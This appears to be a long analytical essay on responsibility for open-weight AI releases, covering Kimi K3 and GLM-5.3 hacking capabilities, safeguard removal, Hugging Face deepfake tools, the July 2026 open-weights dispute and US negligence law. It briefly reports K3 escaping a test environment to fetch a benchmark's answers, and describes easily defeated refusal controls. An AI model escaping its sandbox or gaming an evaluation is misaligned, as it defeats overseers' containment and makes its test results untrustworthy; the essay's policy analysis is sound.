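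Moonshot published the weights on 27 July anyway. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'*, rightly stressed that people running their own copies would have no hosted safeguards. Better refusals would have stopped some casual users, but not skilled attackers, who can remove them with little effort. The model's failure to refuse suggests that Moonshot had neglected a fairly easy precaution.

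The company could have known about the risk four days before publication, if not earlier from its own testing. The institutes updated their page in August, so the company may not have had every figure at the time. It is harder to say whether the risk was substantial. K3 was well short of the best closed models. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* put it at least four months behind them and probably six. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because the institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, and the public can't use them that way. For most attackers the relevant alternative was GLM-5.2, and K3 was clearly better.

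The case for calling Moonshot reckless is weaker than the headlines suggested, because the institutes described a moderate risk and called their results preliminary. The release date is more troubling, because Moonshot already had customers using K3 through a service it could monitor, and each extra week would have given outsiders time to test the model further. Moonshot needed a better reason for publishing on 27 July instead of waiting than having already announced the date.

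In August, K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot could no longer do anything about the copies people had already downloaded.

Moonshot handled its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, differently. When it introduced the model in late October, it said it had removed hacking-related material from the training text and exercises while keeping general programming skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would advance the "absolute frontier of cyber capability".

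On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent. Removing the material therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But K3 had solved only 33.3 per cent, so most of the improvement in hacking over K3 remained, probably because a model that is good at programming is also good at finding mistakes in programs.

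By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, the best rival open-weight model it listed, solved 85.7 per cent of the tasks. The cuts therefore took K3.1 Pro's score from above V4.1-Flash's to below it. This is a real precaution, and Moonshot could cite it if someone called the release reckless, though a model that solves four-fifths of such tasks may still be dangerous. Moonshot argues that open models also help organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

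### GLM-5.3 and a competitor's report

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a harder case than K3, because the company had announced the model's hacking ability before it published the weights at the end of August, so it was clearly aware of the risk. It also spent two weeks strengthening its controls before the release, which suggests that it took the risk seriously.

Fasano and colleagues, who reported in September that simple techniques usually defeated those controls, work for Anthropic. The company sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's cheaper ones, and it benefits if governments and customers come to see open models as dangerous. That is a good reason to look closely at which tests they chose and how they described the results. The results may still be correct, and anyone can check them by downloading the model. The later Firefox experiment also supports their view that the model is good at hacking.

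Lambert's observation that little seemed to change in the model's first month is a partial reply, because it is evidence of how much damage the release did and only indirect evidence of whether Z.ai behaved well. A developer can act recklessly without causing harm, just as a driver can speed past a school without hitting anyone.

The Anthropic report also can't show what Z.ai knew in August, because it came out after the release. If Z.ai's own tests had revealed how easy its controls were to defeat, it released the model knowing that its main precaution was nearly useless. If it had never tried simple ways around the controls, it was at least negligent. Z.ai may also have known the controls were weak but judged that the benefits to defenders outweighed the risk, and it could cite Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 as an example. Outsiders could examine that justification if Z.ai published it with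 the evidence it had at the time.

After September, Z.ai could not claim ignorance of how well this kind of control works. If it protected a more dangerous model in the same way, the case that it acted recklessly would be much stronger.

### Thinking Machines' two questions

Thinking Machines bases its release decisions on two questions. The first is whether the model is safe, which the company tries to answer by finding out what harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is and what happens when someone removes its protections. The second is whether the "ecosystem" is ready, meaning whether the people and organisations that would have to deal with misuse can do so, for example by fixing their systems early or catching an attack in progress.

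The company tested what its Inkling models knew about weapons and hacking, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. It tried direct requests for harmful material and tasks in which the models could use tools. It also gave them harmful prompts paired with similar-looking harmless ones, across 17 languages and in text, images and sound. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

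Of the four outside organisations, Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, including those at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tested for help with weapons and hacking, while Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might deceive people or sabotage their work. Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make existing dangers easier to exploit. Grok's image scandal showed why test scores alone can miss such risks.

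If Inkling later turned out to be dangerous in a way these tests had missed, it would be hard to call its developer reckless. The developer had looked for substantial risks, found none beyond those that existing models already posed, and published an account of its testing. At worst, it could plausibly be accused of doing some of the testing badly.

This was also an easier decision than the ones Moonshot and Z.ai faced. Inkling was not at the frontier, so the second question hardly arose. For a model like GLM-5.3, it would have been the main question, and the answer at the end of August would have been discouraging. Even by November, open-source maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

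For more dangerous models, Thinking Machines proposes releasing in stages. A developer could begin by offering the model through a service it monitors, letting customers adapt the model on the developer's machines, or giving selected defenders early access. At each step it would choose "the most open option the evidence supports" and learn from the results before going further. A model too risky to publish today might become safe to publish once defences have improved.

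The company acknowledges that, although defenders learn by working with capable models, every expansion of access under this plan also lets in more people who might misuse them. The stages also have to move quickly, because lessons about an old model soon lose their value.

A staged release protects people only if the developer is willing to stop between stages. Moonshot offered K3 on its own service for eleven days before releasing the weights, and K3.1 Pro for about as long. This resembles a staged release, but Moonshot had announced the dates beforehand. In Thinking Machines' version, the last step would depend on what people found during the earlier ones.

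### The choices left to a publisher

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights still has important choices to make, beginning with what to train the model on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the selection of training data as a way to make open models harder to misuse. Thinking Machines considers it an open question how much dangerous knowledge developers can remove without reducing general ability. Moonshot's figures suggest that such removal is difficult for hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skill. It may be easier for biological weapons, which depend more on specialised facts.

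The developer also chooses how thoroughly to test. Since anyone can retrain an open model, the consensus document recommends measuring what it could do after someone has deliberately trained it for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Moonshot's 81 per cent figure applies to K3.1 Pro as released. An attacker who put some of the missing material back might get a better result, so a developer that relied on that figure alone would underestimate the risk.

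A developer can decide when to release a model until it publishes the weights. It can make the date depend on test results, ask a government institute to examine the model first, or warn the people whose software the model could break. It can also publish a smaller model and keep the larger one on its own service. A developer can take these steps even if it doesn't believe it can prevent the capability from spreading.

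A developer also chooses its model's licence. Moonshot published K3 under a custom one, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes. Criminals are unlikely to obey licence terms, but the terms can help or hinder honest researchers, who do. One advantage of open weights, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, is that outsiders can check a developer's claims against how its model behaves. Yet Casper and colleagues found that some major publishers of open models don't consistently promise legal protection to people who test their models in good faith, and some put legal or technical obstacles in their way. This makes it less likely that anyone will tell the publisher about a danger before its next release.

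## Who answers for what others do with a model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people decide what the model does. If someone is later hurt, the developer can point to whoever altered the model, the site that hosted the altered copy, the business that built an app on it, and the person who used the app. Even if all of them deserve blame, the developer may too. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes in several countries, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm.

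### From the developer to the person who misuses the model

Suppose a company publishes an image model that refuses to make sexual pictures, but never checks how easily someone could retrain it. A hobbyist retrains it on pornography and uploads the new version to a hosting site. A small business builds a free web app around that version, and a man uses the app to make a fake nude picture of a colleague. Each of them knew different things and could have prevented different things:

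| | What they can know | What they can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | What the model can do, including after hostile retraining, if it runs the tests | Dangerous training and a premature release, but very little once people have copies |
| Modifier | What the new training was for, but often little about how the developer made the original | The loss of safeguards, and the spread of the altered version |
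| Host | What uploaders write about a file, what complaints reveal, and what its own checks find | Easy access to the file on its own site |
| Deployer | Who its customers are and what they ask for | Particular harmful requests, by means of filters, permissions and bans |
| User | What they intend to do | The misuse itself |

The developer usually knows more about the model than the deployer does, but less about how people use it.

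The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes four levels of skill among people who might exploit a model, from ordinary users who rely on published tricks to organisations with resources like a developer's. But a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else, as the hobbyist did. A developer can foresee this because people have already done it to thousands of models.

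Developers can still learn about a model's use after release by watching how customers misuse similar models on their own services, searching hosting sites for altered versions, and embedding hidden signals that help trace a copy to its source. Z.ai and Concordia AI, which wrote the framework, admit that people can remove such signals with some effort. They leave open the question of who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to do harm. Z.ai has a stake in the answer because it publishes such models.

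Those who modify or deploy a model depend on what its developer tells them, which is often not much. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, the page that describes a model, but only 376 had fields on safety and only 106 mentioned an acceptable-use policy. Alibaba has such a policy for its Qwen models, which made up almost a fifth of the sample, but doesn't mention it in their model cards or licences.

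Many of the safety sections warned only that a model might produce harmful content, without explaining how anyone had tested it or what had gone wrong. Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones. Developers also rarely disclosed in any standard way which other models had shaped theirs, so someone modifying a model may not know where its tendency to refuse requests came from. A small business that relies on an uninformative model card has more excuse for missing a danger than the developer that wrote the card. By leaving out this information, the developer also made it harder for everyone who later uses or modifies the model to be careful.

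### A host that says it cannot filter

Hugging Face stores model files and also lets people run models in a web browser through user-built pages called Spaces. It can therefore be both a host and part of a deployment. In July 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan of the Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to the company about research by AI Forensics, which found that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces undressed a picture of a clothed woman in response to a six-word request. Of nearly 500 Spaces, 3 per cent showed signs of checking their outputs, and none checked users' requests.

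The researchers also set up their own Spaces, which they did not advertise as sexual. Of the requests these Spaces received, 73 per cent were sexual, and more than 80 per cent of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. That is more than 58 per cent of all requests, so anyone running such a tool should expect this kind of misuse.

Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some of the people who build these tools, but said it could not technically filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* quotes its executives as writing that, for this kind of pornography, "responsibility lies with society as a whole". After Transformer sent it the addresses of particular models, the company removed some of them. So even if Hugging Face couldn't check everything, it could act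 on the models it knew about, which society as a whole could not do.

One of the AI Forensics researchers argued that lacking "the means or will to moderate" should not exempt Hugging Face from responsibility for predictable results. Hassan asked the company to set out its own duties to prevent misuse and those of the person running a Space, the model's developer and any outside service provider. This is more useful than asking which one of them is responsible, because all four may have failed.

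### Responsibility and control

In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web-publishing project Drupal, argues that when AI causes harm, responsibility should fall on the people who controlled the relevant choices. Developers control training, testing and release. Hosts control what they display about a model's origin and which files they check. Product builders decide what data and tools a model can reach and which actions need a person's approval, and users control whether they deliberately misuse it. Buytaert wants governments to regulate each point of control separately, as they do with driving, where carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and bars need a licence to serve alcohol.

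*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recommends safety evaluations before release, but it places legal responsibility most concretely on downstream parties rather than the original developer: those who deploy modified models, some hosting platforms, and people who cause foreseeable harm through misuse.

Open weights are a hard test for Buytaert's principle because the developer chooses to publish them and loses control of the model when it does. If responsibility depended only on who had control when the harm happened, the developer would bear almost none. A company could then escape responsibility by publishing its weights, while a more cautious rival that kept its model closed would remain answerable for every request.

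Buytaert applies his principle to the decision to release a model, which he counts among the things a developer controls. He writes that if a model made catastrophic harm much easier, release could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. A driver can't stop a parked lorry once it is rolling down a hill, but he could have set the handbrake before he got out. Similarly, a developer has more reason to be careful before release because it will lose control afterward.

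Buytaert's comparisons help show how far this responsibility extends. In many American states, a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later injures someone. The bar doesn't control the customer's car, but it could see that he was drunk. By analogy, a developer's responsibility depends on what it knew or could have found out about the model, as well as on its power to withhold it.

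He also draws a comparison with Drupal, which is not responsible merely because someone runs a fraudulent website with its code. When somebody reports a security flaw, though, Drupal's volunteers keep it private, prepare a fix, and then tell site owners to upgrade. Site owners want that fix, whereas someone misusing an AI model has no reason to install a safer version.

The principle identifies who could have prevented a harm, but not whether they should have. Hugging Face could prevent all misuse of the files it hosts by shutting down, but hardly anyone thinks it should. We also need to know how burdensome prevention would have been and what good it would have sacrificed. A developer's duties can also extend beyond the choices it alone controls. Thinking Machines says it also invests in preparing the people its models will affect, for example by supporting defenders.

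### The open letter and Amodei's reply

Reports that American officials might stop businesses from using Chinese open-weight models prompted 25 companies and organisations to sign "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter dated 24 July 2026. By 3 August Microsoft, one of the first to sign, counted more than 270 signatories. Most of the public argument about open weights that July was not about who answers for what others do with a model.

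The letter's signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without paying to train their own, increase competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, that many outside researchers can find a model's faults and develop safeguards, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. In *Open letters about AI development*, a short chronology of the dispute, Willison (2026) found only the letter's support for distillation surprising. The signatories call distillation a widely used technique that governments should not confuse with misappropriation.

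The signatories also admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the original developer can't control published weights and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude that prohibition would be the wrong response. These risks are also a strong reason for a developer to be careful before publishing, but the signatories don't say so. They make requests only of policymakers and promise nothing about their own testing.

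Dario Amodei's reply, which Anthropic published on 27 July, denied that the company had ever advocated a ban. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's and use them for military dominance or repression. He thinks it is irrelevant to this danger whether the models are open. His second fear is misuse and models that don't behave as intended, and here he thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones. He made three proposals:

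1. Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
2. Act against distillation on an industrial scale.
3. Require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass through tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

The first two proposals would affect which companies can get close to the frontier. Only the third would reveal whether a particular model is safe to publish. Amodei says it would have to apply worldwide, including in China, to be effective.

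He agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control, but not about safety. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He worries most about biology, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to deliver.

Each side has a point, because open models help defenders more in some fields than in others. Hugging Face's investigators needed a model they could run themselves, but a hospital can't protect its patients from a new virus by downloading a model. A developer that publishes a model with strong hacking skills can at least argue that defenders will use them. That argument would be much harder to make about detailed knowledge of how to spread a virus.

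Amodei also disputed the claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. Outsiders can study an open model more closely, but the safeguards they invent won't reach people who prefer the old copy. He mentioned one promising approach, partly Anthropic's own, in which developers train certain abilities into separate modules and can then leave the dangerous modules out of the published version. According to the framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI, researchers have so far demonstrated this kind of method only at small scale.

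### Who stood to gain

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open-weight AI. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits from every additional model people want to run. Hugging Face hosts open models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed ones, and both were preparing to go public while cheap open alternatives threatened their profit margins. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* put Anthropic's valuation in May at $965 billion.

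Amodei wrote that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal. His other proposals could protect them too, since restricting chips and distillation would slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Nvidia would lose sales if America tightened chip controls, so both sides favoured policies that suited their businesses.

These interests didn't determine everyone's position. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reported on the first day that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three biggest names missing from the letter, had the most to gain from a crackdown. But OpenAI and Google signed that weekend. Profit doesn't make either position false, but it gives readers good reason to ask both sides for evidence.

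### Two positions outside the two camps

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and writes as antirez, agrees with Amodei that AI may be very dangerous but disagrees about where the danger lies. He argues that the first serious incident will probably happen inside a leading laboratory, while staff are testing a new model. He also fears leaks more than releases, because a closed model is only a few terabytes of data and one person with access and bad intentions could give it away. Open models, he says, come out after testing, and after similar models have been on sale for some time.

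The break-in at Hugging Face supports Sanfilippo's first point. But his reassurance about open models depends on how their developers behave, and some have published models without presenting evidence of thorough testing. His deeper complaint is that a few chief executives are making choices for humanity without the necessary background or legitimacy. He wants an international safety organisation because he thinks no company should judge alone whether its model is safe enough.

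In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expects criminals to misuse open weights and doubts that open release can last. He recommends stating that prediction honestly, but waiting for a first serious incident, which he calls a "foreshock", before campaigning for restrictions. He reasons that the public resists making sacrifices to prevent disasters but demands action after one. He therefore thinks campaigners should save their influence for dangers where waiting for a foreshock would be too late, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI.

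He thinks there will be warning signs before misuse becomes catastrophic. Hackers might do billions of dollars of damage, but governments would act long before the internet collapsed. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the incidents he looked up is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects even a small AI-assisted attack to cause a panic.

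The strongest objection, which Alexander raises himself, is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI is improving so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between those two points. Suppose the interval lasts six months. If attempts occur at random and average one every two years, the chance of at least one in that time is about 22 per cent. At four attempts a year, it is about 86 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show why it matters whether AI also makes attacks more frequent, as Alexander expects. He adds that hacking alone would probably get people's attention.

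A ban after the foreshock would not recall the weights people already had, so his plan works only if the models published by then are not too dangerous. The plan is also advice about how campaigners should use their influence. A developer whose carelessness caused the foreshock could not defend itself by saying the public needed a warning.

### Four framings of one release

People in this dispute often answered different questions. An American company could publish a powerful model without testing it, while a Chinese company could publish an equally powerful one after three months of outside testing.

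Asking whether to ban open weights hides the difference between the two companies, because either answer would treat their releases alike. The question draws attention instead to the fact that both releases are irreversible, and that a ban might burden harmless users or fail. Buytaert would block a release only with clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of shifting access to another country. The second condition resembles the inevitability argument, but it concerns what a government can achieve, not whether the developer was careful.

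Choosing between America and China draws attention to military power, chips and governments' influence over companies. It would favour the careless company and put the careful one under suspicion. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that officials were considering the disclosure rule in November to discourage reliance on Chinese models without new restrictions. Customers would learn where a model came from, but not whether anyone had tested it.

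When people argue over whether a critic cares about safety or wants protection from competition, they expose conflicts of interest, but they can easily end up discussing only the critic. If Anthropic said that the American company had skipped its tests, we would have reason to check the claim, but we could not learn from Anthropic's motives whether the company had run them.

The remaining choice is whether to judge a category of model or a developer's conduct. Categories are easier to write into policy. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) describes a White House plan of August 2026 for voluntary government testing before release. The plan covered closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and left out American open-weight models, at least initially. Under this plan, the careless company in the example would not be asked to submit its model, although it could never withdraw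 the model once it was released. *Beyond the Binary* proposes instead that decisions about openness should depend on demonstrated safety, not ideology or precedent.

We can distinguish the two companies only by judging their conduct, and this approach has its own limits. Outsiders often lack the records they would need to judge it. Several careful developers can together create a large risk, because small increases add up. And a company can test thoroughly without answering Sanfilippo's question about who gave it the right to decide.

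### Why blame does not come in portions

If we judge conduct all along the chain, we may find several people at fault for the same harm. Blaming one of them more does not necessarily mean blaming the others less. The developer of the image model might assume that it does, and say that most of the blame belongs to the man who made the fake picture and some to the hobbyist and the app's owner, leaving hardly any for itself.

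How much blame a developer deserves depends on what it did, what it knew or should have known, and how its actions contributed to the harm, not on how many others are also guilty. If blame were divided among everyone at fault, a developer would become less blameworthy whenever someone further down the chain behaved worse, and a company could reduce its own blame by adding more middlemen.

Suppose the app had a filter that would have stopped the picture, but the owner switched it off to save money. Now suppose instead that the filter failed because of an electrical fault that nobody could have foreseen. The developer did the same thing in both cases and deserves the same blame, although only in the first is the app's owner also to blame.

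Some people can still deserve more blame than others. The man intended to humiliate his colleague, which is worse than failing to test a model. A person whose action could do harm only in combination with someone else's may also be less responsible than one whose action was enough on its own. But comparing people's blame doesn't require the amounts to add up to 100 per cent. Each of Parfit's two gunmen fired a shot that would have killed the man, and each is fully responsible for the murder.

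Compensation differs from blame because the victim's loss fixes the total. If a victim loses $90,000, the people who owe her money should pay that amount between them, and someone has to decide how much each pays. A company that pays a tenth of the total may be as much to blame as one that pays half.

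## What the law asks about causes, care and third parties

A person who sues a company for negligence in an American court must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. A careless developer could raise the inevitability argument against each of these points. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a late-July analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says there is no precedent on whether releasing a frontier open-weight model that enables a large attack is negligent. Lawyers therefore have to reason from older cases about fires, drugs, guns and tugboats.

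### Harm that would have happened anyway

Courts usually ask whether the injury would have happened even without the defendant's carelessness. According to CALI's *Negligence*, part of a legal textbook, if it would have, the plaintiff has typically failed to prove causation. A developer's lawyers would probably start with this rule, because it is close to the premise that one developer makes little difference.

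The but-for test gives an absurd result when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it. Each can truthfully say the house would have burned anyway, so neither would have to pay. Minnesota's supreme court rejected that result in a 1920 case against a railway. The American Law Institute later adopted the same approach in section 27 of its Restatement Third of Torts, a summary of the law that judges often consult. The rule, quoted by the Petrie-Flom Center (2022), is that each such act "is regarded as a factual cause of the harm". Judges can therefore reach the same verdict as Parfit did about his two gunmen. According to Sebok's *Damages*, if both people were at fault, each is liable for all or part of the damages.

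This exception is narrow. The Restatement does not bind judges, and the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin (2021) reports that the highest court in Massachusetts kept the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

Williams and colleagues use an asbestos example to warn companies against lowering their safeguards to match a competitor's. A man works at five asbestos mines, each run by a different company, none of which protects him. Exposure at any two mines is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer that usually affects the lining of the lungs. Each company can say that he would have become ill even if it had protected him, because the other four did not. Yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

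This goes further than the case of the two fires, because no single mine could have made him ill. According to the law firm Morrison Mahoney, the Restatement handles such cases by looking at sets of causes. Any two mines are enough to cause the disease but one is not, so each mine is a necessary part of a sufficient set, and all five count as causes.

The analogy works when several models contributed to one person's injury. Suppose people used five companies' image models to make fake nude pictures of the same woman, and the pictures from any two would have been enough to make her lose her job. The analogy works less well when a criminal uses one model and ignores four others that would have served him equally well, because the four unused models played no part in the crime, whereas the miner breathed dust from all five mines.

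The inevitability argument usually relies on an alternative that the attacker could have used but didn't. Suppose a criminal attacks a clinic with a model that Alder published after Birch had published an identical one. Alder would say that the criminal would otherwise have used Birch's copy, so the clinic's claim fails the but-for test. The clinic could answer that Alder's model was still a cause, even though a substitute was available. A gunman who shoots a man dead has killed him, even if the man had already swallowed a fatal dose of poison. But the gunman acted directly, whereas Alder only made somebody else's attack possible, so a court might give more weight to the attacker's alternatives. If Birch had only planned to publish, Alder's position would be weaker, because the court would have to guess whether and when Birch would have gone ahead.

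When judges calculate damages, they can also consider whether the loss would have happened anyway. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy fell from a bridge, grabbed a power company's live wire and died from the shock. New Hampshire's supreme court reasoned that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the wire had cost him almost nothing in future earnings. If the fall would have left him disabled, the company should pay only for what he could have earned with that disability. A developer might seek a similar reduction if it could prove that the same victim would have suffered the same attack a week later. It would need evidence about that particular victim, which a general forecast about the spread of AI cannot provide.

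### Proving that carelessness mattered

Even if everyone agrees that a criminal used a particular model, the victim has to connect her injury to what the developer did wrong. If the developer skipped its safety tests, for example, she must show that testing would have led it to withhold the model or make it safer. The developer can reply that the tests would have found nothing.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers, Ramakrishnan writes that judges often relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole category of plausible claims. For instance, when a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the user would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after taking twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. The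 appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. A victim could argue the same about an untested model that helped with the kind of attack the missing tests would have looked for.

Publishing the weights makes evidence harder to find. A closed service can log what its customers ask for, but someone who runs their own copy may leave no record outside their own computer. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse incentive to choose the riskier release. Negligence law partly counteracts this incentive, because a company that publishes weights without adequate reason is more likely to be found careless, and courts are often more lenient about causation when the carelessness is clear. He also worries that lawsuits discourage companies from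 investigating risks, since test results can prove that a company knew of a danger, which can expose the company to punitive damages.

If the victim can't tell whose model the attacker used, she might rely on *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made it, many to the same formula, and she could not identify the one that had supplied her mother. California's supreme court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each would owe a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

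Victims of open-weight models may face the same difficulty, and a developer that made records impossible has little ground to object that they are missing. But the pills were interchangeable, whereas models differ in what they can do and how well their developers tested them. Developers give most open weights away, so a court would have to measure market share by something like download counts, which include harmless uses and miss copies that people pass on or alter. A careful developer with a popular model might then pay more than a careless one with a dangerous model. New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), partly because guns are not interchangeable and their makers did not all create the same risk. No court has applied market-share liability to AI models.

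*Sindell* would in any case solve only the problem of identifying the developer. If the victim knows that the attacker used Alder's model, and Alder argues that Birch's would have worked just as well, dividing liability by market share doesn't help her.

### When somebody else commits the crime

A developer may argue that it is not responsible for an injury because a criminal freely chose to misuse the model it released. Courts sometimes accept this argument, particularly when nobody could have expected the crime. They accept it less readily when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Under section 449 of the older Restatement Second, such a crime does not prevent the defendant from being liable.

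Ramakrishnan uses the example of Robert Stevens, a newspaper photo editor who died in 2001 after someone sent anthrax through the post. His widow sued the US government, claiming that poor security at an army laboratory had let someone steal the anthrax. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's supreme court held that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. The court did not decide whether the government had been careless, but it ruled that the thief's crime was not a reason to dismiss the case at the outset.

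The anthrax case closely resembles one in which a company stores a dangerous model and lets somebody steal it. It resembles deliberate publication less closely, and a developer would compare publication to ordinary trade. Courts have held that car dealers need not check whether customers have driving licences, even though some buyers will obviously drive badly. Judges limit the duty of care in such cases partly because they don't want to discourage useful businesses.

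Ramakrishnan thinks similar limits may be right for many uses of AI. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a digital wallet. Holding the developer liable simply for making the theft possible would punish it for making a model that teaches well. If a university carelessly retrains a sound model and the retrained model misdiagnoses a patient, he would not normally blame the original developer unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. But he calls the view that developers should never answer for foreseeable misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible." He leaves open exactly how far their duty should extend.

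A developer's own safety documents can weaken its defence. Williams and colleagues note that a company which recognises a risk, introduces safeguards and then weakens them because of a competitor can hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable. A publisher would have the same difficulty if its own tests had shown that people could easily remove a model's refusals.

Giving a model's weights away does not make the developer immune from liability. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) compares the idea that it should to an old rule that shielded charities from lawsuits, which courts have largely abandoned. Donors can still have to take care even when their gifts do a great deal of good.

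Releasing a model for free may, however, rule out a product liability claim. American product liability law covers commercial sale or distribution, and in some cases it requires no proof of carelessness. Ramakrishnan thinks it might cover a company that publishes weights to win business for its other services, but almost certainly not a company with no commercial motive. Someone harmed by the noncommercial company's model could still sue for negligence. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product.

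### Helping a criminal knowingly

Suing a developer for aiding and abetting a crime is much harder than suing it for negligence. After a gunman from the Islamic State group (ISIS) killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, one victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their services. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) because the companies had not knowingly given substantial help with the attack. It considered creating such platforms no more culpable than creating email or mobile phones.

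Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Liability Under Antiterrorism Act* (2023) notes that the Court left room for claims against a company that "provides such dangerous wares" that selling them to terrorists could count as helping with a foreseeable attack. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon is a more plausible candidate for such a claim than a social network. But a developer that publishes one model for everybody would naturally compare itself with Twitter, and publishing a model to the world is different from supplying it to a known terrorist group.

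The Court also rejected a claim against gun makers in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico alleged that the makers kept supplying American dealers they knew were selling guns to traffickers. A federal statute bars most lawsuits over crimes committed with guns, so to qualify for an exception, Mexico had to show that the makers had aided and abetted illegal sales. The Court unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this, because knowing that some dealers break the law and failing to stop them does not amount to joining in their crimes.

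These decisions would help a developer accused of being a criminal's accomplice. *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, suggests that the reasoning in *Taamneh* could extend well beyond terrorism. But a plaintiff suing for negligence does not have to prove that the developer knew about any particular criminal or wanted him to succeed. The statute that blocked Mexico's ordinary negligence claims protects the gun industry, not AI companies.

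### When the whole industry is careless

In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the east coast of the United States ran into a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Most tug companies didn't supply radios either, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable. He wrote that an entire industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution, and that for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

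Common practice still counts as evidence of what is reasonable. A developer that did what every competent rival does can argue that it took proper care, and a plaintiff can use the same practice against a developer that did less. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it by retraining it to do harm, so a later publisher of a more dangerous model would struggle to claim that nobody had thought of such a test. But the clauses that let companies match a careless competitor cannot determine what the law requires of them.

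Hand later suggested a rule for judging carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose extra tests and repairs would cost a developer $2 million and reduce the chance of a $1 billion attack by one percentage point. They would prevent $10 million in losses on average, so skipping them would be careless under Hand's rule.

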